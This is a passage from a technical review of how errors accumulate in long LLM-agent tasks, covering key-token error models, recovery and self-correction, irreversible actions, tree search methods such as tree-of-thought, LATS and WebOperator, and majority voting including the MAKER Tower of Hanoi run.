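Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that LeCun's formula goes wrong by treating all tokens alike. Most tokens in a text are easy to predict from the words around them. The ones that matter are key tokens, such as a factual claim or a logical "not", which depend on distant context or general knowledge. If *k* of the *n* tokens are key tokens, the probability of a correct text is roughly

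$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

where *e*_key is the error rate for key tokens and *e*_non the much lower rate for the rest. Arbuzov and colleagues cite studies suggesting that about 5% to 10% of tokens are key tokens.

Whether a long text stays correct depends on how the number of key tokens grows with length, not on that percentage alone. In the table below, the error rate is 1% for key tokens and zero for all others.

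| Growth of key tokens | 100 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 9% of the text | 91% | 0.01% | practically zero |
| Square root of the length | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Ten more each time the length grows tenfold | 82% | 67% | 55% |
| 9% of the text, up to a maximum of 50 | 91% | 61% | 61% |

In the first row, the probability still shrinks exponentially, just more slowly than if every token carried the same risk. Arbuzov and colleagues think one of the slower patterns is more realistic, because even a book-length argument may rest on a limited number of decisions. But their best measurement fits the first row, because they found that about 9% of tokens in natural text are key tokens and describe this share as stable. Their evidence for a maximum is indirect and comes mainly from a method that discards 99% of a model's stored context and loses less than 1.5%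 in accuracy.

The error rate for ordinary tokens also has to keep falling as the text gets longer. If it stayed at one in 100,000, a text of a million tokens would almost certainly contain such an error, though perhaps a harmless one. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured all three quantities on the same benchmark, so their model is a hypothesis about why long texts stay coherent, not a fit to data.

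The idea of key decisions is still useful for agents. If an agent opens the wrong customer's account, it may carry out every later step correctly and still affect the wrong person. Checking the account number once would help more than checking every sentence the agent writes.

### Errors that an agent can repair

In Miranda's recovery model, an agent goes off track with probability *e* at each step and gets back with probability *r*. Its long-run share of time on track is *r*/(*e* + *r*), because departures and returns must balance. For an agent that starts on track, the probability of being on track after *n* steps is

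$$P_n = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 10%, the two models soon diverge:

| Steps | On track, with recovery | No error so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 90% |
| 100 | 91% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 0.004% |

After 1,000 steps, the agent has almost certainly made several mistakes, but it is probably on track anyway. This depends heavily on the recovery rate, *r*. If *r* is 1%, the agent is on track only half the time, and if *r* is 0.1%, only 9% of the time.

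Miranda proposes comparing the two models by measuring success at different lengths and seeing which curve fits better. Miranda expects recovery to come from a strict checker such as Lean, which rejects an invalid step so that the system can go back and try another. Self-conditioning is a reason to doubt that *e* and *r* are constant when a model works alone, because each mistake left in the text makes the next one more likely.

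### Whether models find their own mistakes

An agent has to notice an error before it can repair it, and early results on this were discouraging. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists among the field's important negative findings that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning without outside grounding, such as a failed software test.

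Part of the difficulty is that a review can also spoil right answers. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a second look repairs half of its wrong answers but changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy afterwards is

$$0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.50 = 0.905$$

which is hardly an improvement. If the model had been right 95% of the time, the same review would have reduced its accuracy to about 93%. The more accurate a model already is, the fewer false alarms it can afford. A compiler error or a failed test tells an agent that something needs fixing, so it has less reason to tamper with work that was right.

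More recent work suggests that models can recognise many of their errors but often don't. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Tsui in which models corrected planted errors that seemed to come from a user but left identical errors alone in their own output. This "blind spot" rate averaged 64.5% across 14 open-source models. Adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%, or to about 7% if the reduction applies to the average.

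Petrova and Vejsiu's explanation of the blind spot is unconvincing. They argue that it occurs when a quantity *ρ*, which measures how much an error grows as the model processes the text, is at least 1, and that a prompt such as "Wait" corrects it if the prompt's strength exceeds (1 − *ρ*)/(1 + *ρ*). But when *ρ* is at least 1, that threshold is zero or negative, so any prompt that has an effect should correct the blind spot. Tsui's result does not depend on this theory.

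The benefit of "Wait" contrasts with another result from Sinha and colleagues, who told models to check their previous total on every turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma3 models with chain-of-thought did better at first, then collapsed sooner because the extra checking used up the available space for text. Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. The tasks differ in how much work a check requires. An error in a short answer may be obvious on a second look, but a model has to redo 100 additions to confirm a total after 100 turns, and it could make a mistake in any of them.

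### Errors that nobody can undo

All of this concerns mistakes that the agent still has time to fix. If it emails confidential records to a stranger, realising this on the next step is too late. Suppose an agent takes *m* actions that it cannot reverse, and each has a probability *e* of being a harmful mistake. LeCun's formula then applies to those actions alone:

$$P(\text{no irreversible error}) = (1-e)^m$$

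This formula does not include the recovery rate *r*, so being good at repairing errors does not help. An agent could be on track 91% of the time and still be almost certain to cause irreversible harm eventually.

Reasoning can help if it catches the mistake before the agent acts. If the agent's first choice is wrong 1% of the time and it catches 90% of these errors before acting, the error rate *e* falls to 0.1%. The agent can then take ten irreversible actions, rather than one, and still have a 99% chance of avoiding harm. But keeping that 99% chance over 10,000 actions would require an error rate of about one in a million.

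The exponent is the number of irreversible actions, so an operator can also reduce the risk by having the agent take fewer of them. Suppose an agent needs 1,000 steps to reorganise a database and has a 0.1% chance of making a serious error at each step. If it works directly on the live database and every error is permanent, it has a 37% chance of finishing without a serious error. If it does the first 990 steps on a copy and only the last ten change the live database, its chance of avoiding a permanent error rises to 99%, provided that the agent or someone else finds and fixes any mistakes in the copy before those last ten steps.

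Some errors become irreversible only after a while. A shop can correct a wrong price on its website until a customer buys the product. If an agent has a 10% chance of repairing the price on each step, about 59% of such errors will remain after five steps but only about 0.5% after 50. Backups and delayed payments give the agent, or a person, more time to find a mistake, but they don't help if the agent never recognises it and nobody else checks for it.

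## Whether tree search can recognise its own wrong branches

Tree-of-thought offers another way to recover from a mistake, which is to drop the bad line of reasoning and continue from an earlier point instead of correcting it. This only helps if the evaluator, usually the same model that generates the reasoning, can identify which lines are bad. If the agent has already acted on a bad line, it must also be able to undo those actions.

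### How the search works

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes the search in terms of states. A state consists of the problem *x* and the reasoning steps written so far, *z*₁ to *z*ᵢ. The model proposes next steps, which the paper calls thoughts, and the software adds each one to the current state to make a new state, which the evaluator scores.

The designer decides how long a thought should be. It might be one equation, one crossword answer or a plan for an essay. A thought has to be short enough for the model to produce varied options and long enough for the evaluator to judge, which usually rules out single tokens.

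The best-known example is the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24. The player must use each number exactly once. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, a search could go like this:

1. The model proposes several first steps. One is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Another is 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13.
2. The evaluator labels each state "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", depending on whether the remaining numbers can make 24. Nothing can turn 10, 13 and 13 into 24, so the second state should get "impossible". The software samples three labels per state and combines them into a score.
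3. The software keeps the five best states. From 4, 4 and 10, the model proposes 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6.
4. The model proposes 4 × 6 = 24, and the software returns the full solution, (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24.

This is a breadth-first search, which extends every surviving state by one step before going deeper. The classical version keeps all states, but Yao and colleagues keep only the few that score highest, so their search permanently discards a correct state that scores badly.

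Depth-first search follows the most promising state until it reaches an answer or the score falls below a threshold. If the score falls too low, the software prunes the state, so it never explores anything that follows from it, and backtracks to the previous state to try the next proposal. Yao and colleagues used this method for five-by-five crosswords. After each new word, the evaluator judged whether the model could still fill in each remaining clue, and the software backtracked if the evaluator rated any clue "impossible".

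### What the 2023 experiments showed

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 relatively hard games of 24 in May 2023. Tree-of-thought solved 74% of them, and a single chain-of-thought solved 4%. About 60% of the chain-of-thought attempts had already failed after the first equation because the remaining numbers could not make 24.

Tree-of-thought cost $0.74 per game, roughly 150 times as much as one chain-of-thought. Sampling 100 separate chains cost $0.47 per game, and at least one was right in 49% of games. Tree-of-thought generated fewer tokens than those 100 chains and still solved more games, so its advantage did not come merely from generating more text.

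The game suits this method unusually well. There are fewer than 4,000 possible sequences of steps, so an ordinary program can try them all, and judging whether three small numbers can make 24 is fairly easy. The 4% is also a poor baseline for current systems, because a reasoning model can try an approach, abandon it and try others within one chain of thought.

To find out whether proposing or evaluating was the harder job, Yao and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 in one role or both:

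| | GPT-4 evaluates | GPT-3.5 evaluates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 proposes | 74% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 proposes | 31% | 19% |

A weaker evaluator cost GPT-4 only 10 percentage points, while a weaker proposer cost it 43.

Evaluation was harder in the crosswords, where the search solved 4 of 20 puzzles. GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct but rare words. For example, it took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". Without pruning, the search reached the correct solution in four puzzles, including three that the pruned search had not solved within its limit of 100 steps. But it returned the correct solution in only one of the four, and the share of correct words fell from 60% to 41.5%.

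### How evaluator errors add up

The model samples its scores as well as the steps it proposes, so it may label the same step "sure" in one run and "impossible" in the next.

A*, a classical search algorithm, is guaranteed to find the lowest-cost path to a goal if its estimate of the remaining cost is never too high. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual name for this condition, admissibility. Nobody can show that a model's sampled scores satisfy it. Sharon adds that in tree-of-thought it is not even obvious what the cost of a reasoning step would be.

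Suppose that only one branch leads to the right answer and that the evaluator keeps it with probability *q* at each level. After *d* levels, the branch survives with probability

$$P(\text{branch survives}) = q^d$$

If *q* is 90%, the right branch has a 73% chance of surviving three levels but only a 12% chance of surviving twenty. To give it a 90% chance of surviving twenty levels, the evaluator would have to keep it about 99.5% of the time at each level. If the model also fails to propose the right next step 5% of the time, the original chances of surviving three and twenty levels fall to 63% and 4%. Search is less likely to fail on problems with many routes to a solution, because it can lose one route and still succeed.

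Like an unsound critic in LLM-Modulo, the evaluator can also accept wrong branches. Suppose 10% of the candidates are right, and the evaluator accepts 90% of right ones and 10% of wrong ones. Then

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.5$$

so half of what it accepts is wrong.

A larger search has more chances to find the right answer, but it also has more chances to find a wrong answer that the evaluator scores highly. If the evaluator gives 1% of wrong candidates the top score, a search that looks at 100 wrong candidates has a 63% chance of finding at least one with that score.

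### How accurate the evaluator has to be

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) tested how much accuracy tree search needs. A small open model, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries and short Python programs to solve mathematics problems. The paper compared tree search with two simpler methods. Re-ranking samples a few complete programs and returns the one with the highest score, and iterative correction repeatedly revises a complete program.

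The first experiments used simulated evaluators, which had access to the right answer but inverted the score at a set rate. When the evaluator was accurate 80% of the time or less, tree search did worse than both simpler methods. At 90%, it improved sharply and began to beat them. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower.

Chen and colleagues then showed real evaluators pairs of programs, one right and one wrong, and counted how often the right one got the higher score. Guessing would give 50%.

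| Evaluator | Spider (database queries) | Bird (database queries) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| CodeLlama-13B, trained to evaluate | 69.7% | 62.1% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4 | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |
| GPT-3.5, shown the program's output | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |

The fifth row shows how much it helps to run the program first. The researchers examined 50 of CodeLlama's mistakes on Bird and found that in half of them it had chosen a program that would not run, an error any computer can detect with certainty.

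Better evaluators still did not make tree search worthwhile in these tests. With the trained evaluator and the programs' output, tree search got 67.5% of the Spider questions and 21.7% of the Bird questions right, compared with 70.3% and 23.7% for re-ranking. Tree search did slightly better than re-ranking on mathematics, but the test covered only 100 problems and the difference was not statistically significant.

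In 28 cases on Spider, re-ranking found the right query and tree search did not. In 17 of them the evaluator scored a wrong query above a right one, and in the other 11 the search stopped before finding a right one. When a wrong partial program gets a high score, tree search keeps building on it and rarely returns to the alternatives.

The full comparison omits GPT-4, the only evaluator above 90% on mathematics, because Chen and colleagues considered it too expensive. The models are also old, so the 90% threshold and the reasons for it matter more now than the scores in the table.

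Many later systems train a separate evaluator, often a process reward model, to score intermediate steps as well as final answers. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey of such systems by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), concludes that tree search works best when software can reliably check the final answer or the evaluator is very accurate. It reports that published gains over greedy decoding in mathematics and programming are routinely 10% to 40%, but describes search over retrieved documents as fragile when the scores are noisy.

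Those gains are measured against a single greedy attempt, so they do not contradict Chen and colleagues. Re-ranking also beats a single attempt if its evaluator is good enough, and it uses much less computation than tree search. A fair test would compare tree search with re-ranking, using the same evaluator and the same amount of computation for both.

### Branches that say much the same thing

Even a perfect evaluator can only choose among the branches it receives. Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026), in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, note that the branches in tree-of-thought tend to "cluster around similar content". They used several methods to generate eight responses to each creative writing prompt, then counted how many were meaningfully different. Tree-of-thought with one level of branching produced an average of about 2.0 meaningfully different responses at a temperature of 0.5 and 2.8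 at a temperature of 1.

Suppose each distinct approach to a problem has a 20% chance of working. There is an 83% chance that at least one of eight independent approaches works. If the eight branches amount to only two approaches, that chance falls to 36%, even though the software still uses the computation needed for eight.

Asking the model to list different options in one response does not necessarily help. Sharon warns that such lists tend to converge on a few high-probability ideas and can be less varied than separate samples. Bamberger and colleagues had more success assigning each branch a different approach before the model started writing, which raised the average number of distinct responses to between 4.2 and 4.9. They tested this on creative writing, where variety is easy to produce and many answers can be good, so the gain might be smaller on a problem with one right answer.

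### Searching over actions

Tree-of-thought searches only over text. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to agents. Its method, LATS, carries out actions during the search, so the evaluator scores each action after its result is available.

LATS adapts Monte Carlo tree search, the method used in the Go program AlphaGo. It starts each round by selecting a state to continue from. Moving down the tree, it picks the state *s* with the highest value of

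$$V(s) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(p)}{N(s)}}$$

where *V*(*s*) is the state's estimated value, *N*(*s*) is the number of times the search has visited it, *N*(*p*) is the number of visits to its parent *p*, and *w* sets how strongly the search favours unfamiliar states. Suppose *w* is 1 and the search has visited the parent 12 times. A state with value 0.6 and ten visits gets about 1.10, while a state with value 0.5 and two visits gets about 1.61. The search therefore tries the second one, even though it looks slightly worse so far.

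LATS then samples several actions from the chosen state, carries them out, and scores each result by combining the model's own rating with how often the model proposed the same action. LATS continues from the best result until the attempt ends, then uses the outcome to update the value of every state along the path. If the attempt failed, the model writes a short explanation of what went wrong, which LATS adds to later prompts.

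Zhou and colleagues first tested LATS on 100 HotPotQA questions, which require information from at least two Wikipedia articles. With GPT-3.5, an ordinary agent that reasons and acts in a loop answered 32% correctly, and LATS answered 63%. But the test environment told the agent whether each answer was right, so LATS could keep searching until it succeeded or ran out of attempts. The best of 50 ordinary attempts reached only 38%, so the search helped. However, the result cannot show that an agent recognises its own wrong answers, because the environment identified them for it.

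The programming test is closer to real use. On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, GPT-4 solved 80.1% of the problems on its own and 92.7% with LATS. During the search, the software ran tests that the model had written, and it ran the benchmark's real tests only at the end. This check can still fail if the model misunderstands the task, because it may then write a wrong program and a wrong test that the program passes.

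On WebShop, the simulated shop, LATS bought a product that met every requirement in 38% of 50 tasks. The ordinary agent managed 28%, the best of 30 ordinary attempts 32%, and human experts 59.6%. LATS therefore succeeded on three more tasks than the best of 30 attempts.

### Search on websites

In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) tested search on copies of real websites, including shops and forums. At each step, their agent explored up to 20 states before committing to the best path it found. GPT-4o judged from screenshots whether the agent had succeeded, failed or was on the way to success, and the software averaged 20 of these judgements. Search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on the 910 tasks of VisualWebArena and from 15.0% to 19.2% on the 812 tasks of WebArena.

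They also varied the evaluator on 200 of the VisualWebArena tasks:

| Evaluator | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None (no search) | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one judgement | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o, average of 20 judgements | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's own success check | 43.5% |

Replacing GPT-4o's averaged judgement with a check that is always right raised the success rate by 6.5 percentage points. The agent still failed on more than half the tasks because it never reached a successful state within its limits. One limit was five actions, which is too few for some tasks.

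Koh and colleagues also tried re-ranking, in which the agent completes several whole attempts and the same evaluator picks the best. The success rate levelled off at about 30%, so tree search did better here, unlike in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. One plausible reason is that a website responds to every action, which gives the evaluator a result to assess at each step, whereas an unfinished database query produces none.

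Search may not be the best use of computation. *Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents* (2025) describes a GPT-4o agent that learns from a memory of earlier tasks. The agent outperformed this tree search on VisualWebArena and used far fewer tokens.

Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025), in *WebOperator*, built a more careful search and added its parts one at a time, using 155 WebArena tasks and GPT-4o:

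| Version of the agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Basic agent, one action at a time | 74 (47.7%) |
| With filters for invalid actions | 83 (53.5%) |
| With several varied proposals per step | 85 (54.8%) |
| With simple tree search | 80 (51.6%) |
| With the full WebOperator search | 93 (60.0%) |

With simple tree search, the agent completed five fewer tasks, a difference that could be chance. Most of the later improvement came from better rules for choosing the next action, such as postponing risky ones. The gain from filtering out invalid actions, such as clicking a disabled button, was about as large as the full search's gain over no search. The complete system succeeded on 54.6% of the full set of 812 WebArena tasks.

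### When the agent cannot go back

In a written puzzle, backtracking is easy because the software can restore the earlier text. LATS relies on returning to earlier states, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some environments do not allow this. On a website, much of the state is on a server the agent does not control.

Koh and colleagues' agent could backtrack because it ran on copies of websites. To return to an earlier state, their software reset the whole site and repeated the actions that had led there, since the browser's back button can lose text the agent has typed. Nobody can reset a real shop's website this way, and repeating the same clicks may lead somewhere else if a price or a page has changed.

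WebOperator handles changing pages by replaying the actions in a second browser tab. Before each action, it compares the page with the one it saved earlier and stops the replay if they differ. This protects the agent's place in the first tab, but not data on the server. If both tabs use the same account, an order placed in the second tab still goes through.

Search can increase the risk of irreversible harm when an agent explores by acting, because the agent carries out many actions it will later abandon. One of them could be a purchase that is hard to undo. If each action has a 0.1% chance of causing permanent damage, an agent that takes five actions has about a 0.5% chance of causing it. An agent that tries 100 actions to find the best five has about a 9.5% chance.

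WebOperator tries to identify destructive actions in advance. It treats most button clicks as potentially destructive and postpones them, unless the button has a label like "search" or "back". After each action, it also checks whether the browser's request to the server only fetched data, which is probably harmless, or submitted or deleted data, which probably is not. Only about 37% of the actions it flagged beforehand changed anything permanently. The false alarms delay useful actions, but that is less harmful than failing to flag a destructive one.

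If the second check finds a permanent change, the software discards all earlier states and restarts the search from the current one, so the agent doesn't try to return to a state that no longer exists. Restarting doesn't cancel the order, however, and Dihan and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can miss destructive actions on unusual pages.

### Simulating actions before taking them

Koh and colleagues suggest training a world model, like the one in LeCun's proposed design, so that the agent can search over predictions instead of trying actions for real. The agent could then compare placing an order with cancelling it without doing either.

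If a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets an entire five-step simulation right 77% of the time and a twenty-step one 36%. Zhou and colleagues' programming results suggest that real feedback helps. RAP, an earlier method with a similar search, relies on the model's own predictions and solved 63.1% of HumanEval problems with GPT-3.5. LATS, which ran the code, solved 83.8%. The methods also differ in other ways, so running the code may not account for the whole gap.

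Searching over predictions can also favour plans that look good only because a prediction is wrong. Suppose an agent has to free up space on a server and compares 20 plans. Deleting one large folder gets the highest score because the model predicts that it contains temporary files. If the folder holds the company's only backups, the plan won because of a mistaken prediction. Simulating the plan again with the same model may well repeat the mistake.

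## Whether voting over many samples removes errors

An agent can also sample many lines of reasoning and choose the answer most of them reach, which requires no evaluator. The most impressive result for voting is on the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle that reasoning models failed in Apple's 2025 experiments. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can't rest on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 1,048,575 for 20.

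### The dispute over Apple's experiments

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle without using tools. The models did well with a few disks, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. They failed at about the same number of disks even when the prompt included the solution algorithm.

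In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, the scientist Gary Marcus called it embarrassing that LLMs cannot reliably solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that first-year students can program a computer to solve. He admitted that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, but replied that people invented computers to do such tedious work reliably.

Other critics blamed the test. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Lawsen also argued that long lists of moves in the Tower of Hanoi exceed output limits. At ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for about 12 disks. Lawsen acknowledged that most models failed before nine disks and attributed this to models cutting their answers short. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, the models nearly always succeeded,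 though Lawsen ran few trials.

In reply, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible river puzzles and the largest towers. They also noted that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, long before the models could run out of space.

Another explanation is that small errors accumulate. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, calculated that a model with 99.99% accuracy per move would complete the 8,191 moves for 13 disks only 44% of the time. But the same model would solve eight disks 97% of the time. For the success rate on eight disks to fall to 8%, the error rate would have to be about 1% per move.

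Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling caused the failures by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero. The model did slightly worse without the randomness. It solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, whereas with sampling it solved 18.2% of them and failed completely at nine disks.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle a few moves at a time, sending a new prompt with the resulting position after each set of moves. The model still struggled with about eight disks or more. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

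### Taking the most common answer

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced a simple form of voting. It samples several chains-of-thought for one question, ignores the reasoning, and returns the most common final answer. This beat a single greedy chain on all four language models in the paper. Each sampled answer is a draw from the model's distribution of answers, so with enough samples, voting returns the answer with the highest total probability.

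The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) gives the intuition that different valid lines of reasoning should converge on the one right answer, while mistakes are more likely to scatter. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, the right answer will win a vote over many samples even though most of the votes are wrong.

Voting fails if one wrong answer is more common than the right one. With only two possible answers, the chance that the right one wins is:

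| Votes | Right answer has 60% probability | Right answer has 40% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

In both columns the agent becomes more consistent, but in the right-hand one it becomes consistently wrong.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analyses 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to each of 128 mathematics problems. A single answer was right 27% of the time on average, and the accuracy of majority voting levelled off at about 43%. The model produced at least one right answer to 98% of the problems. On more than half of the problems, it gave the right answer at least once but gave a particular wrong answer more often.

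*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) proves for a simplified model that the failure rate of voting approaches a fixed floor as the number of votes grows, so extra votes cannot remove all errors. If longer runs also eventually stop improving, the better method for a very large budget is the one with the lower floor.

### How MAKER works

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied voting to every move instead of only to the final answer. Their system, MAKER, solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi in over a million moves without an error.

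MAKER calls the model once per move. The prompt contains the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk clockwise to the next peg if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model returns its move and the new position, which the software puts in the next prompt. The prompt does not grow as the moves add up, and it contains no history of the model's own mistakes that the model might continue.

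For each move, the software samples replies until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. With *k* = 3, three identical replies are enough, but if one of the first three differs, the winning answer needs at least four votes.

MAKER also discards replies longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and samples new ones. Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate rose from around one in 1,000 to about one in ten once replies passed roughly 700 tokens. In one long reply, the model failed to account for disk 2 being underneath disk 1. It listed three legal moves when there should have been one, then repeated its reasoning until it reached the token limit. Working out a move takes only a few lines, so a long reply was usually a sign that the model's reasoning had already gone wrong.

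### The probability of a perfect run

Let *p* be the probability that a reply is right, and assume that all wrong replies are identical, which is the worst case for the vote. Suppose the right answer wins by *k* in a sequence with *w* wrong votes and *w* + *k* right ones. That sequence has probability *p*^(*w*+*k*)(1 − *p*)^*w*. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability *p*^*w*(1 − *p*)^(*w*+*k*).

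The ratio between these probabilities is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*, whatever *w* is, so these are also the overall odds that the right answer wins. One of the two answers eventually has to win, which gives

$$P(\text{right move}) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

If a task has *s* steps, each with the same *p*, the probability of getting them all right is

$$P(\text{perfect run}) = \left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

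For the 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle, this comes to:

| Required lead | Replies right 99% of the time | Replies right 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | practically zero | practically zero |
| 2 | practically zero | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | over 99.99% |

At 99% accuracy, raising the required lead by one vote makes the odds of a wrong move 99 times smaller, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. Meyerson and colleagues show that the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of votes grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

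Voting removes errors only if each vote covers a small piece of work. If a reply contained 1,000 moves, each 99% likely to be correct, only about one reply in 23,000 would get every move right. The software would need a huge number of samples to find several that agreed.

### Why the run succeeded

Meyerson and colleagues first estimated several models' error rates on a random selection of moves, then calculated how much each model would cost to use for a 95% chance of a perfect run. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, and set *k* to 3. The first vote on each move used temperature 0, and later votes used 0.1.

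Among the proprietary models, the reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors per move, but gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest projected cost. More expensive reasoning models would have cost more than gpt-4.1-mini even if they never made a mistake, because the task needs over a million calls.

Neither the strategy in the prompt nor making one move per call can explain the success on its own. The reasoning models in Apple's study also failed when they had an algorithm to follow. An agent that made one move per call, with one error in 1,000 moves and no voting, would solve the eight-disk puzzle 77% of the time but would practically never solve the 20-disk one.

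MAKER shows that an agent can be extremely reliable even though it samples every reply. But its reliability came from ordinary software that divided the task, counted votes and threw away suspicious replies. The model was small and did little reasoning.

This result does not guarantee that voting removes every error. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) describes MAKER's voting as "stochastic redundancy", and the formula never gives a success probability of exactly one. By the rule of three, a million moves without an error show with 95% confidence that the error rate with voting is below about three in a million. At that upper limit, about 95% of further million-move runs would fail.

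The puzzle is also unusually well suited to voting, because every move has one right answer and software can tell whether two replies match. If an agent drafts ten replies to an angry customer, the wording will differ, and something has to judge which ones mean the same thing. The puzzle's strategy is also a complete algorithm, which a few lines of code could carry out perfectly. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and say they wanted to test how reliably models carry out instructions.

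In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let the model decide how to divide a problem, and took votes on both the division and the results. With enough votes, the system multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers with about 95% accuracy. A person no longer had to specify the steps, but the answers were still easy to compare.

### When samples share a mistake

The formula assumes that every move is equally easy for the model, but in the actual run, the move at step 10,241 took 18 votes to settle. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and one list ran from 14 down to 2. The right move was to take disk 2 from the top of that peg. In the wrong replies, the model mistook disk 14 for the top disk and put disk 13 on that peg, which is illegal.

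Meyerson and colleagues reproduce two wrong answers that contain this same move but have the new position written differently, so the software counted them as separate candidates. If the model had written the position the same way each time, the software would have added their votes together, and the right answer would have had stronger competition.

Such correlated errors also occurred on other moves. When the researchers kept long and badly formatted replies, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent. Discarding those replies removed some of the excess.

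A single bad step can ruin a long task. If the model favors a wrong answer at one step, requiring a larger lead in the vote makes failure more likely. When the wrong answer has a 60% probability, the right answer wins only 23% of the time with a required lead of *k* = 3 votes, and about 2% of the time with *k* = 10. The whole run cannot succeed more often than that, however accurate the model is on the other million steps.

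*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes a similar voting system for businesses, assumes that errors are independent if each sample uses a different random seed. The seeds do make the draws independent, but every draw comes from the same token distribution, so if the model tends to misread a prompt, every sample has the same tendency. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, which might help if the misreading depends on the wording.

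Adding a different model helps less when both models fail on the same problems, as Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B tended to do on mathematics problems in Iyengar's data. Splitting the samples between them raised the share of problems with at least one right answer by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures had been independent. Agents working on real software issues also share failures. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 26 of the 500 issues were not solved by any of the 175 agent systems compared.

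### Voting without reasoning

Sinha and colleagues compared majority voting against chain-of-thought on their running-sum task. They had Gemma3 12B answer without reasoning, sampled enough answers to use about as many tokens as one chain-of-thought, and took the most common answer. Voting did only marginally better than a single direct answer and much worse than chain-of-thought.

With two words per turn and no reasoning, the model could hardly ever keep the total, so the right answer seldom had a majority. Taking more samples does not lengthen the computation behind each answer, which was too short. With one word per turn, the model's first answers were nearly always right, yet voting still helped very little. This is plausibly because all the samples in a turn read the same history, including any earlier mistakes, whereas MAKER starts each move with a fresh prompt.

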